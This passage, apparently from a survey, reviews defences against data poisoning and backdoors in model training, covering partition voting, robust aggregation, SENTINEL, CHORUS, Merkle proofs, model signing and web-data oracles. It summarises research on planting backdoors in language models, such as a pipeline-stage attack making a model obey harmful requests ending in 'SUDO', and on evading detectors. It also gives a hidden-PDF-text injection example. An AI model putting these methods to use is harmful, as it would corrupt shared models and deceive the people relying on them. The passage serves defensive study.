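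Planting half a million documents through comments on other people's websites would be hard, but a compromised supplier could do it more easily. If 100 suppliers contribute equally, each provides 1% of the text, ten times the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used.

### Dividing the data among models that vote

Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to corrupt many sites. But one person can register many sites, and the check works only for data that several sources hold. Each of the four hospitals has patients that the others have never seen, so those patients' records can't be compared across hospitals.

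Another approach divides the data and compares the models trained on them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed it for classifiers, which are models that choose one answer from a fixed list. It works as follows:

1. The developer chooses a number of parts, k. A formula computes a number from each training item's contents, and that number alone decides which part the item joins. Adding other items cannot move it.
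2. The developer trains a separate classifier on each part. The training has to be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same classifier.
3. When a new input arrives, all k classifiers vote, and the answer with the most votes wins. A fixed rule settles ties.

An item that an attacker inserts ends up in exactly one part, so it can affect only one classifier and change only one vote. Levine and Feizi assume the worst, namely that a single bad item gives the attacker complete control of that vote. The number of inserted or deleted items that cannot change the answer is then at least:

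⌊(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2⌋

The brackets mean rounding down, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if the current winner would. The formula divides by two because each vote that moves from the winner to the runner-up narrows the gap by two.

Suppose there are 200 parts and the vote is 130 to 50, with the remaining 20 votes spread over other answers. If the attacker inserts 39 items and switches 39 votes from the leading answer to the runner-up, the result is 91 to 89 and the answer doesn't change. With 40 items the attacker can force a tie at 90 to 90, which the tie rule decides. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may join a different part. The attacker could therefore alter 19 items without changing the answer, while 20 might be enough for a tie.

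The developer doesn't need a clean copy of the data to use this guarantee. If the vote on the data they have is 130 to 50, and the attacker inserted no more than 39 items, then the clean data would have given the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, and the guarantee applies to one input at a time. On a harder input the vote might be 95 to 90, and three inserted items could reverse it.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that voting protects against backdoors as well as ordinary poisoning, provided the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on unpoisoned data.

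Splitting the data lowers accuracy, since each classifier learns from only 1/k of it. The loss is small when the data is simple. Levine and Feizi split a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits into 1,200 parts and still classified 95.85% of test images correctly. For half of the test images, the answer was correct and guaranteed not to change after up to 448 insertions or deletions in the training data.

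Photographs were much harder. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories, the results were:

| Number of parts | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| 250 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 23.20% | 44.52% | none: fewer than half were correct |

More parts allow a larger voting margin in principle, but here they made each classifier so weak that the votes were split and the margin shrank. Even the best arrangement tolerated only nine changes among 50,000 images.

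A later method, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), strengthens the guarantee somewhat by reusing each item in several classifiers according to a fixed pattern. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), these voting schemes already come within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the paper's unproven conjecture is right and the schemes use the learning method that needs the least data. Large gains would then have to come from models that learn more from fewer examples.

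Levine and Feizi assign items by content, but the argument also works if the developer assigns them by supplier. Suppose each of 200 suppliers has its own part, so that it can change only one vote however many files it falsifies. Overturning a vote of 130 to 50 then takes about 40 corrupt suppliers. If each supplier has a 1% chance of being breached, the chance of at least one breach is 87%, but the chance of 40 independent breaches is practically zero. This is the clearest case in which having many suppliers makes corruption harder. The protection fails if one person can open 40 accounts, so the developer has to know who the suppliers are. It also works badly if each supplier has too little data, or data too unlike the others', to train a useful classifier alone.

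### Why this is hard with large language models

The guarantee can never cover more than k/2 items, even if every classifier agrees. To rule out any effect from 250 poisoned documents, a developer would therefore need at least 500 separate models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on 260 billion tokens. Splitting that data among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens, enough for only 26 million parameters at 20 tokens per parameter. Such a model would be far too small to be a useful assistant, and the developer would have to run all 500 to answer each question.

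The actual protection might be stronger than the guarantee. The formula assumes that one document is enough to change a vote, but in experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 documents failed to plant a backdoor. If every voting model required 250, an attacker would need 10,000 documents to change 40 votes. This extra protection is unproven, and very small models trained on little data may behave differently.

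Votes are also harder to count when the answer is open-ended text rather than one of ten categories, because two language models can give the same advice in different words. The models could vote on one token at a time, but a long answer would then be safe only if the voting margin held at every token where a change would matter.

It would take less computation to train one large model on everything and divide only the fine-tuning data. Levine and Feizi did something similar for attacks that change labels but not images. All their classifiers shared a component trained on the unlabelled photographs, and only the labels were divided among them. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 89.02%, and for half of the test images the prediction was guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker changed up to 392 labels. But this approach depends on the shared data being clean. If someone has poisoned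 the pretraining text, all the voters start from the same compromised model and may all give the attacker's answer when they see the trigger.

Partition aggregation is therefore better suited to narrow tasks with a fixed list of answers, such as a set of possible diagnoses. Even there, the four hospitals would have only four votes. If all four agreed, one corrupt hospital could not change the diagnosis, but two could force a tie. If the vote was three to one, a single corrupt hospital could force a tie.

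## Training a shared model with participants who may cheat

Training separate models that vote reduces accuracy, so the four hospitals would probably rather train one model together. They can do this without pooling their records, but a cheating participant can then change the model directly instead of planting poisoned documents.

### How participants divide the work

Federated learning has a coordinator, and each round goes as follows:

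1. The coordinator sends the current model to every hospital.
2. Each hospital trains its copy on its own records for a while.
3. Each hospital sends back an update, which lists how much every weight changed.
4. The coordinator averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts the next round.

Fully decentralised training has no coordinator. Each hospital trains its own version of the model, sends it to its neighbours (the participants it is directly connected to), and averages the versions it receives with its own. Over many rounds the versions become more similar. A harmful change takes longer to reach distant participants than it would with a coordinator, but honest participants help spread it by averaging it into their own models and sending those on.

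Both arrangements are forms of data parallelism, in which each participant holds the whole model and trains it on different data. If the model is too big for each participant's machine, they can split it between them using pipeline parallelism. A language model is a stack of layers, and each participant holds a group of neighbouring layers, called a stage. The first stage turns text into numbers called activations and passes them to the second stage, which processes them and passes its own activations on. The last stage makes a prediction and measures the error. Correction signals called gradients then pass back through the stages, and each participant uses them to adjust its own layers. Large projects often combine the two methods by giving several participants a copy of each stage.

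In data parallelism, a cheating participant can propose any change to any weight, and nobody else sees the data used to produce it. Its influence is limited because its update is averaged with everyone else's. A cheating participant in the middle of a pipeline can alter only its own layers and the messages it sends, and it never sees the text. But the next stage has no other source of activations for that batch, so false activations can't be averaged with honest ones. Errors can also grow as they pass through later stages, which may make an honest participant further along appear responsible.

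### Limiting what one update can do

Suppose five participants propose a change to one weight, and the proposals are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 100. The mean is 20.8, although four of the five proposals are close to 1. With a plain average, a cheating participant who knows or can guess the other proposals can choose the result exactly. To make the mean 5, for example, the cheater would send 21.

Robust aggregation replaces the mean with a rule that limits the effect of extreme values. The median, the middle value when the proposals are in order, is 1.0 here. The trimmed mean drops the b highest and b lowest values and averages the rest. With b = 1, it drops 0.9 and 100 and gives 1.03. Both rules guarantee only that the result lies between the lowest and highest honest values, provided that fewer than half of the participants are attackers for the median, or at most b are for the trimmed mean.

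Krum, a rule from 2017, compares whole updates instead of treating each weight separately. If there are n participants and at most f attackers, the coordinator gives each update a score:

score = the sum of squared distances to the n − f − 2 nearest other updates

Krum then applies the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so each score uses the two nearest updates. A proposal of 1.0 scores 0.01, and the proposal of 100 scores over 19,000. Krum's guarantee requires n to be greater than 2f + 2, so 100 participants can include up to 48 attackers. Protecting against even one attacker requires at least five participants, so the four hospitals could not use it.

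All these rules rely on bad values standing out, so an attacker can get past them by staying within the normal spread. Suppose five honest participants propose 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two attackers both propose 0.8. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.9, even though the attackers' proposals are within the honest range. A shift of 0.1 in one weight is harmless, but the attackers can push every weight in whatever direction they choose, in every round.

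Attackers can shift the shared model further when honest participants have different data. A children's hospital and a cancer clinic see different patients, so their updates point in different directions. If the five honest proposals were −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, two attackers proposing −1 would move the median from 1 to 0, ten times as far as before. Tightening the rule to prevent this would also exclude the honest hospital with the most unusual patients, whose records may be the most useful for improving the model.

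*A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that attackers could defeat Krum and similar rules by estimating the spread of honest updates and keeping their own updates within it. In another attack, called model replacement, an attacker enlarges its update until the average becomes the attacker's own backdoored model. In 2022, Shejwalkar and colleagues countered that attacks are much weaker under conditions realistic for large commercial systems.

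Much of this dispute depends on how many participants an attacker controls. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier papers on defences, which assumed that between 19% and 47% of participants were attackers. Nobody is likely to control a fifth of the phones in a system with millions of users. But one dishonest hospital in a group of four is 25% of the participants, and in an open network where accounts cost little, one person may run many of the participants.

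### A backdoor planted from one stage

Averaging rules do not apply to the messages between pipeline stages. Until recently, the known attacks on pipelines were crude. One from 2024 flipped the signs of activations, which damaged the model enough that anyone monitoring its performance would have noticed.

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, planted a backdoor that left the model's normal performance almost unchanged. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on conversations about finance. They split the model into four stages of four layers each and assigned each stage to a different participant, with the attacker controlling the second. The attacker wanted the model to answer harmful requests whenever they ended with the word "SUDO".

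Before the joint training began, the attacker took the public base model, froze every layer outside its own stage, and trained that stage to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. It then subtracted the original weights from the new ones to get the changes that would add the backdoor.

During the joint training, the attacker did its assigned work, but every 25 steps it also added a tenth of the difference to its own weights, until it had added the whole difference. The model still learned about finance, and its error on test conversations was nearly the same as without the attack. When the trigger was present, the model answered 94% of harmful requests. A model fine-tuned without an attacker answered 20%, because fine-tuning alone had weakened its safety training.

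Ersoy and colleagues then put the finished model through further safety training. The backdoor still worked on just over 60% of harmful requests. When the attacker had instead added the whole difference at the start, the same safety training removed the backdoor, so the gradual method was harder to undo as well as harder to notice.

The attacker has to know the base model and which layers it will receive. The base model is easy to know, since participants who don't trust one another can hardly train a secret model together. An attacker who doesn't know its layers in advance could prepare a difference for every possible stage, though this would take more training.

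Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model, split in one way, and did not test any defence. The attacker was the only participant holding its stage. If seven honest participants had held copies of that stage and averaged their weights with the attacker's, they would have diluted each addition to an eighth of its size. The attacker could try larger additions, but these might be easier to spot. Many open projects give each stage to several participants, but nobody seems to have tested the attack against this kind of averaging.

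### Checking the messages between stages

The surest way to catch cheating in a pipeline is to have two participants do the same work and compare their results, but this halves the speed of training. Dolatabadi and colleagues at Pluralis Research, a decentralised training company, propose SENTINEL, a check that needs less computation. It places trusted computers, called verifiers, between the stages, and all messages go through them.

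For a warm-up period, only honest participants take part, and each verifier learns what normal messages look like. It keeps a running average of the activations it sees, updated at every step:

new average = 0.9 × old average + 0.1 × mean of the current messages

The verifier keeps a similar average for gradients. After the warm-up, it measures how far each message is from the average in four ways, including the typical size of the gap and the share of numbers whose sign has flipped. It flags a message if any of the four distances is unusual compared with recent honest ones. A participant normally loses its place after five flagged messages, though a long run of clean ones reduces the count. An extreme deviation leads to an immediate ban.

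The main experiments trained a model with 600 million parameters on 128 machines, split into 16 stages of eight. Two machines in each stage were attackers, and only a quarter of the attackers were active at once. When attackers sent only zeros as activations, the model's final error, or loss, was 11.76 without SENTINEL and 3.81 with it, compared with 3.82 in normal training. The verifiers banned these attackers after an average of 6.5 steps.

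Dolatabadi and colleagues summarise detection with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of banned participants who were attackers) and recall (the share of attackers who were banned):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The paper claims detection scores consistently above 90%, but its results are more mixed. Detection did score 100% on many individual attacks. When three of the eight machines in each stage were attackers using a mixture of methods, F1 was between 86.7% and 89.5% on three sets of training text. On a larger model with 4 billion parameters, F1 was 79.6%, and the verifiers missed almost a third of the attackers.

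SENTINEL caught none of the attackers who flipped the signs of gradients. When they flipped just 1% of the signs, the final loss was 3.99 instead of 3.82, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 16% less probability. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that attacks which escape detection do little harm, and these were far less destructive than sending zeros, but a company paying for the training would notice the difference.

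SENTINEL was also tested against an attacker who knew how it worked. The attacker kept a running average with the same settings as SENTINEL and sent messages that drifted slowly from that average towards a chosen target. The verifiers caught every such attacker and banned no honest participants. Without SENTINEL, the same attack raised the loss to about 7.8.

However, that attack was designed to ruin training. An attacker planting a backdoor has no reason to raise the loss, and Dolatabadi and colleagues list backdoors among the threats that SENTINEL does not address. Their mathematical guarantee covers how close training gets to a good solution, not whether the model behaves safely when its input contains a trigger. Neither they nor Ersoy and colleagues tested the pipeline backdoor against SENTINEL.

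The method also needs an honest majority in every stage. The experiments guaranteed this by placing exactly two or three attackers among each stage's eight machines, but an open network could not guarantee it. If each machine independently had a 25% chance of belonging to an attacker, a stage of eight would lack an honest majority about 11% of the time, and at least one of 16 such stages would lack one about 86% of the time. More machines per stage would reduce the risk, provided the organisers assign them at random and one person cannot enter hundreds of machines.

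SENTINEL also assumes that the verifiers and the first and last stages are honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues expect the project's organisers to run them, and estimate that a verifier costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a training machine. This arrangement is affordable, but it gives the organisers the kind of central control that decentralised training is supposed to avoid.

### Neighbours that test one another's updates

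*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) presents CHORUS, a backdoor defence designed for fully decentralised training, where no coordinator sees all the updates. Participants start from the same language model and leave its weights unchanged. Each trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, and exchanges adapters with its neighbours.

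In the experiments, 16 participants trained for 24 rounds. Each had three neighbours and data with a different mix of tasks. One participant was an attacker, who put the word "BadMagic" into some of its training examples and replaced the answers with a refusal. The attacker wanted to make everyone's model refuse requests containing that word.

Without a defence, the attack had no apparent effect for about ten rounds. Then refusals rose sharply, and by the end the models of the attacker's neighbours refused between 48% and 63% of requests with the trigger, depending on the model and data, even though they had never trained on a poisoned example. In some runs, at least one honest participant's model refused every such request.

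CHORUS makes each participant test an incoming adapter before averaging it in. The first test uses prompts that contain a few sample questions and answers, including a refusal to answer a question that contains an odd word, such as "Placid". The tester then asks a new question containing that word. Language models tend to imitate samples, but a backdoored adapter copies the refusal much more readily than a clean one. The tester doesn't need to know the real trigger. Everyone who received the adapter votes, and it is rejected if most of them saw refusals on more than 25% of prompts.

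The second test checks for a memorised refusal. The testers pool phrases that the adapter tends to produce. Each tester then measures how much more likely a phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as a sample answer. The increase is large for a clean adapter but small for a backdoored one, which already assigns its memorised phrase a high probability. In one case, the phrase's average log-probability per token rose by 1.07 for the testers' own adapters and fell by 0.08 for the attacker's. A tester rejects an adapter if the rise is less than a tenth of the rise for the tester's own adapter.

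With CHORUS, the attacker's neighbours refused at most 2.2% of requests with the trigger. A hypothetical perfect defence that knew who the attacker was did at most 0.6 percentage points better. The participants rejected every adapter that the attacker sent and no more than 4.7% of those from honest participants. AlignIns, an existing method that Biswas and colleagues adapted for comparison, rejected more than a third of the adapters from honest participants. It rejects adapters that differ from the rest, so it almost always rejects some when participants have different data.

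Biswas and colleagues also tried an attacker who knew which odd words the testers would use and trained its adapter not to copy refusals in the first test. The others had excluded the attacker in round 5, but when they checked it again in round 15, all three of its scores in the first test were below 25%. They would have readmitted it based on that test alone, but the second test still detected the memorised phrase. In the end, the neighbours refused 2.2% of triggered requests, compared with 62% without CHORUS.

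This is useful evidence, but it comes from a single run, and the attacker adapted only to the first test. Biswas and colleagues did not test an attacker that also varies the wording of its refusals so that the adapter has no fixed phrase to memorise.

A more serious limit is that CHORUS looks only for refusals, which it recognises from a list of 18 phrases such as "I cannot". If a hospital planted a backdoor that made the shared model give a harmless diagnosis whenever a certain phrase appeared, CHORUS would miss it because the diagnosis would contain none of the listed phrases. Testing how an adapter behaves might also detect other backdoors, but someone would have to design tests for each kind of harmful behaviour, and there are very many.

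One attacker among 16 is only about 6% of participants. Biswas and colleagues also tested two and three attackers, and CHORUS again rejected every adapter the attackers sent, but no honest participant in these tests had more than one attacker as a neighbour. CHORUS assumes that most of every participant's neighbours are honest. Someone who could open two accounts next to the same participant would break that assumption without controlling much of the network. If the four hospitals were all neighbours of one another, the assumption would hold against one cheat but fail against two. CHORUS's checks also made each run take three to four times as long.

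### What live projects check

Several groups have trained large models over the internet. Allen and colleagues write in their survey that the industry has mostly tried to show that this is feasible. It is harder to tell how well the projects could withstand an attack.

The simplest check is to choose who takes part. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using only approved participants, and never more than 14 at once. Participants in training Psyche Consilience, which has 40 billion parameters, also needed approval. Approval keeps out Sybil accounts, but an approved participant can still cheat or be hacked.

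*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger project that anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips could join. It produced a 72-billion-parameter model whose test scores were broadly comparable to those of LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre. Because of the hardware requirement, running dozens of fake participants would have been expensive, unless a cheater could make one set of chips pass for several.

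A system called Gauntlet chose which updates to use in each round. A validator, which is a computer that scores the participants, ran these checks:

- It checked that every participant was online and working from the current version of the model.
- It applied a sample of the updates to the model, one at a time, and measured whether the model's predictions on a small batch of text improved.
- It compared the improvement on text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. A participant whose update helped more on the other text received a negative score, since it had probably copied someone else's work or skipped its own.

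The validator combined these scores with each participant's past record and selected the best updates. Updates were also scaled to a typical size before averaging, which prevents the simplest form of model replacement.

These checks suit a project that pays people for computing and wants to catch freeloaders. They are less suited to catching a backdoor, because an update can improve predictions on ordinary text while planting a hidden behaviour. The pipeline backdoor barely changed the error on ordinary conversations, so it would probably have passed a check of that error alone. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the training method behind the project, confirms that participants earned rewards based purely on their updates. The validator did not verify how participants had produced them.

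Anyone could join the training of Covenant-72B, but other parts of the process were centralised. The organisers prepared the training text and assigned it to participants, who contributed computing power but no data. Participants exchanged their updates through storage run by one company, Cloudflare. Anyone who took over the validator could have decided which updates entered the model.

Pluralis uses pipeline parallelism. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* explains that this method lets people join with consumer hardware too small to hold the whole model. Pluralis reports training a model with 7.5 billion parameters on more than 1,700 consumer-grade graphics chips in a run open to the public. According to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, several devices hold copies of each stage of the model, so training can continue when some leave. The company ran a test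 with a 13-billion-parameter model in September 2026.

A training run that anyone can join may still get most of its computing power from the organiser. Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) presents Pluralis's 8-billion-parameter run of June 2026 as part of a movement of independent contributors, but Pluralis's own public dashboard at one point showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power and contributors 8%. The company's large share makes an attack by outsiders harder. It is unclear whether the run used SENTINEL.

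It is also unclear whether anyone has attacked these projects. Lidin and colleagues' description of Gauntlet explains what the checks are for but gives no figures on how many cheats they caught. To test the defences, the organisers would need to let a hired team join under ordinary accounts and try to plant a harmless backdoor, then publish how often the team succeeded.

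## Proving that data are unaltered and where they came from

Voting and robust aggregation limit the damage after a bad contribution has arrived. When a file arrives, a developer can also check whether it came from its stated supplier and whether anyone has changed it since the supplier issued it. Cryptography makes both checks possible with little computation, even for very large datasets, but it cannot establish whether the contents are true.

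### Three claims about a record

A record's integrity (nobody has altered it), its origin and its truth are separate claims, and each needs its own test. The developer checks integrity by comparing the record's hash with one computed earlier, and checks origin using evidence that only the stated source could have produced, such as a signature. To check truth, someone has to examine the patient or find an independent account.

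Schneier on Security's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* recommends authenticating sources, signing sensor data and comparing several input channels. Authentication and signing test where data came from, so only the comparison could expose a false reading from a genuine sensor.

### Protecting a million records with one hash

A hospital could hash a million records separately. But anyone who wanted to check a single record would then need a trustworthy copy of the whole list of hashes, which takes up 32 megabytes at 32 bytes per hash. A Merkle tree reduces what needs protecting to one hash. For eight records, the hospital builds the tree like this:

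1. It hashes each record, which gives h₁ to h₈.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. The pair h₁ and h₂ gives h₁₂, and so on up to h₇₈.
3. It pairs the four results and hashes again, which gives h₁₋₄ and h₅₋₈.
4. It hashes those two together. The result is called the root.

Changing any record changes its hash, every hash above it and the root.

The developer, who already has the root, receives record 3 from the hospital along with three hashes, h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₋₈. The developer hashes the record to get h₃, combines that with h₄ to get h₃₄, then with h₁₂ to get h₁₋₄, and finally with h₅₋₈. If the final value equals the root, record 3 was in the original set. To pass off a false record, an attacker would need to find different data with the same hash, which isn't feasible with a sound hash formula.

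The proof needs one 32-byte hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of records the tree can hold. A tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 records, so a proof for one record among a million takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For the 400 million images of LAION-400M, it would take 29 hashes, or 928 bytes.

The hash of a short medical record can reveal what the record says. If a record contains little more than a patient number and "penicillin: yes" or "penicillin: no", anyone who sees its hash can hash both versions and see which one matches. The hospital can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it and revealing that number only to people who may see the record.

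A tree can also prove that a record is missing if its builder sorts the records by their hashes. The proof is the two neighbouring records between which the missing one would have to lie. Someone must first check that the whole tree is sorted, because otherwise the builder could hide a record in the wrong place. An author could use such a proof to learn whether a developer's declared dataset includes a particular article. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such yes-or-no answers "membership access". They argue that people need it to find out whether a developer used their personal information, and that no current policy requires it.

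### What signatures and shared logs add

An attacker who replaces both the dataset and the root can still fool the developer, so the hospital signs the root, and that one signature covers all one million records.

Two gaps remain. If the hospital corrects the false penicillin entry and signs a new root, the signature on the old root is still valid. An attacker who controls the download site can therefore keep serving the old dataset, and it will pass the developer's checks. The hospital, or a thief with its key, can also sign two different roots and show one to the developer and the other to an auditor, who will each see a valid signature.

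A blockchain helps with both problems because all its readers see the same finalised entries in the same order. If the hospital posts every new root there, the developer and the auditor can each look up the latest one and will find the same root. Each entry is also dated, so a root posted on 1 March proves that the data existed by then, but not how long before that a doctor wrote the records.

Readers can get most of this without a blockchain. Web browsers already rely on certificate transparency, a system of public append-only logs that list the certificates websites use to identify themselves. Carlini and colleagues recommend something similar for training data, so that a hacked maintainer cannot quietly give different versions of a dataset to different users. A log's operator could still show different entries to different people, so outsiders have to compare the roots they receive. The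 four hospitals know one another and could exchange and countersign their roots. A blockchain is more useful where the readers are strangers who would not accept any one organisation as the log's keeper.

Posting a root commits the developer to a dataset but does not prove that the developer trained on it. Allen and colleagues describe the belief that a record of provenance proves provenance as a common misconception about AI and blockchains.

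### Hashes against swapped images

Hashing has had one good practical test, as a defence against split-view poisoning. In this attack, someone buys an expired domain and replaces the images that a dataset's list of addresses points to. To prevent this, the dataset's maintainer publishes a hash of each image as it was at collection, and the downloader discards any image that no longer matches its hash. A swapped image always fails this check, so the dataset only loses a few images, which does far less harm than training on poisoned ones.

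Harmless changes fail the check too. Websites resize pictures, crop them, replace them with sharper versions or save them in a new format. Carlini and colleagues measured the cost on Conceptual Captions 3M, a captioned image set for which they had the original files from 2018. When they downloaded the same addresses again in 2023:

| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| In the original dataset | 3.3 million |
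| Still online | 2.9 million |
| Still online and matching the original hash | 1.1 million |
| Still online but changed | 1.8 million |

A developer who enforced the hashes would have kept a third of the dataset. Only 0.4 million images had gone offline, so most of the loss would have come from images that failed the hash check.

Nearly all of these hash mismatches are probably false alarms. Carlini and colleagues found that about 183 million images in LAION-400M had changed between the dataset's release and August 2022. They looked at a few thousand of the domains hosting changed images, including the 700 with the most, and none seemed malicious. Their trial attack on a copy of the dataset used 1,000 images. A strict hash check would have excluded those images, but also at least 183 million others.

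One remedy is a perceptual hash, which stays the same, or nearly so, when an image changes only slightly. COYO-700M came with hashes of this type. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. A developer could instead inspect each changed image as if it were new. That keeps more data, but it brings back the inspection work that the hashes were supposed to save.

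Text has the same problem. Shen and colleagues point out that two passages with the same meaning but slightly different wording have entirely different hashes. If a developer's dataset contains a copy of an article with one corrected typo, a Merkle proof that the original is absent will be valid, and the article's author will wrongly conclude that the dataset does not contain their work. Shen and colleagues suggest that cryptographic methods may suit mainly the parts of a dataset that have only one possible form, such as metadata and training times.

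A maintainer who adds hashes to an old dataset needs to compute them from copies of the images made before any attack. Otherwise, the hashes will match any images an attacker has already swapped in.

Hashes protect data only if someone checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub, two older sets of face images, included hashes but had no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each set and found only one per set that could check the hashes. The one for FaceScrub did so by default, while the one for PubFig required users to run a separate script. The LAION-5B project made a different mistake by at first releasing only hashes of each image's address and caption, which could not reveal that someone had replaced the image.

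### Signing model files

Exact hashing suits model weights better than web images, because nobody has an innocent reason to resize or re-encode a released model under its old name. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, publishes a signing format called Model Signing. The model publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights and configuration, and the publisher signs the list of hashes. The user's software later recomputes the hashes, checks the signature and confirms that it came from the expected signer.

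Publishers often lose keys or leave them where thieves can find them. Sigstore, a public signing service that works with this format, avoids long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as company email, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links the account to a fresh key. A public log records the event. Someone who steals the account can still sign a false model, but the real owner can notice this by checking the log.

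Nvidia signs models it publishes in its own catalogue, which is evidence that a large publisher can use the method routinely. It is less clear how many users check the signatures. The experience with face datasets suggests that few will unless their software does it for them.

Signing would protect users against an intruder at a model hub who swaps the weights after the publisher has signed them. It would also protect them against a host that passes on an altered file, as long as they receive the file and can check it. But an attacker can publish a backdoored model under a name one letter away from a well-known company's and sign it with a valid signature. Users are safe only if their software requires the right signer's signature, and someone has to specify who that signer is.

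A more serious limit is that a signature does not reveal tampering that happened before signing. In the SolarWinds attack, hackers altered the company's software before the company signed it, so customers received the malicious update with a genuine SolarWinds signature. The pipeline backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted would get through in the same way, because a participant adds it during training and the project then unknowingly signs the backdoored weights. Allen and colleagues consider public hashes of open models useful for confirming that a copy is authentic, but warn that a model's identity does not establish that it is trustworthy.

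### Proving what a website sent

Many useful records can be reached only through a login, and the organisations that hold them do not digitally sign them. A patient might download her record from a hospital's website and offer it to a developer training a diagnostic model. The developer cannot tell whether she edited the file first.

The patient can tell from the encrypted connection between her browser and the hospital that the page came from the hospital, but she cannot use the connection to prove this to anyone else. The connection uses TLS, the standard protocol for secure web traffic. At the start of a visit, the browser and the website agree on a secret key, which they use to encrypt messages and detect changes made in transit. Because both sides hold the same key, the patient could use it to produce a fake message from the hospital that looks exactly like a real one.

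An oracle can solve this by keeping the complete key from her until it is too late to cheat. *DECO* (2019) introduced a method that needs neither the website's cooperation nor trusted hardware. It works roughly as follows:

1. The patient's software and the oracle open the connection together. Each holds part of the secret key, and the website sees an ordinary visitor.
2. The patient logs in and requests her record. She needs the oracle's help to produce valid messages, but the calculation hides her password and the record from the oracle.
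3. The hospital sends the encrypted record. The patient commits to it, meaning that she fixes exactly what she received, before she gets the rest of the key.
4. She uses a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that a statement is true, to show that the record has some property. She could prove that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth.

*DECO* states two guarantees: the oracle accepts only if the data came from the named website and the statement about the data is true, and it learns nothing else about the data. "True" here means that the statement matches what the website sent. If the hospital has the wrong date of birth for a 17-year-old patient, she can produce a valid cryptographic proof that she is over 18.

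Allen and colleagues describe two other designs. In the first, trusted hardware fetches the page and signs a statement of what the page contains. They consider this the only practical choice at present for large calculations on private data, such as running or training a model. However, the user has to trust the hardware's manufacturer and anyone with physical access to the machine. In the second, the patient's traffic passes through the oracle, which keeps a copy of the encrypted messages. This proxy method is simpler and faster than sharing the key.

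The proxy method is also easier to attack. The patient knows the whole key, so she could forge a reply if she were able to insert it into the connection between the website and the oracle. To do that, she or an accomplice could announce false internet routes, a technique that Matter and Tran simulated against IPFS. Allen and colleagues recommend the shared-key method when the stakes are high.

The shared-key method still requires trust in whoever runs the oracle. If the oracle gives the patient its part of the key early, the two can forge any page. The developer can avoid this by acting as the oracle. For public facts such as share prices, oracle companies usually have a committee of servers fetch the data separately and combine the answers, which can work if fewer than a third of the servers are dishonest.

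Companies already offer all three designs, often under the name zkTLS. Chainlink's product includes *DECO* and an earlier hardware-based system called Town Crier, and the Ethereum Foundation has built an open version of the shared-key method. This is good evidence that oracles work with real websites, but much weaker evidence that they withstand people with a strong reason to cheat.

### Joining oracles to protected training

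An oracle can deliver a genuine medical record to a developer who then leaks it. *Props for Machine-Learning Security* (2024) proposes "protected pipelines", or props, to cover the rest of the journey. The aim is to open up data behind logins, which by one estimate that Allen and colleagues cite amount to about a hundred times as much as the public web. For the diagnostic model, a protected pipeline would have these stages:

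1. The developer runs the training software inside trusted hardware. The patient's software first checks the hardware's attestation of which code is running, to confirm that the only output will be a trained model.
2. An oracle brings in her record from the hospital's website, over an encrypted channel, with evidence of where it came from. The pipeline accepts only websites on an approved list.
3. The hardware trains the model and releases it with a certificate that names the approved sources and the training software. The developer never sees the records.

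The hospital does not have to change its website, and it may not know that the patient has exported her record. That makes the scheme easy to start, but it also means the hospital has no chance to correct an outdated record before the developer uses it.

*Props for Machine-Learning Security* describes the scheme as practically realisable today. Its parts exist, but Allen and colleagues list efficient training inside trusted hardware as an open research problem, because encrypting everything that enters and leaves the hardware can slow data-heavy training substantially. The scheme also depends on the hardware being secure, because an attacker who breaks it may read the records or forge the certificate even if the oracle is sound.

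A working pipeline would make some attacks harder. Allen and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who adds hidden text to a PDF of his bank statement. A human reader still sees the real balance, but the lender's AI model reads a much larger one. If the model accepts statements only through an oracle, the applicant cannot use the doctored file, because his bank never issued it.

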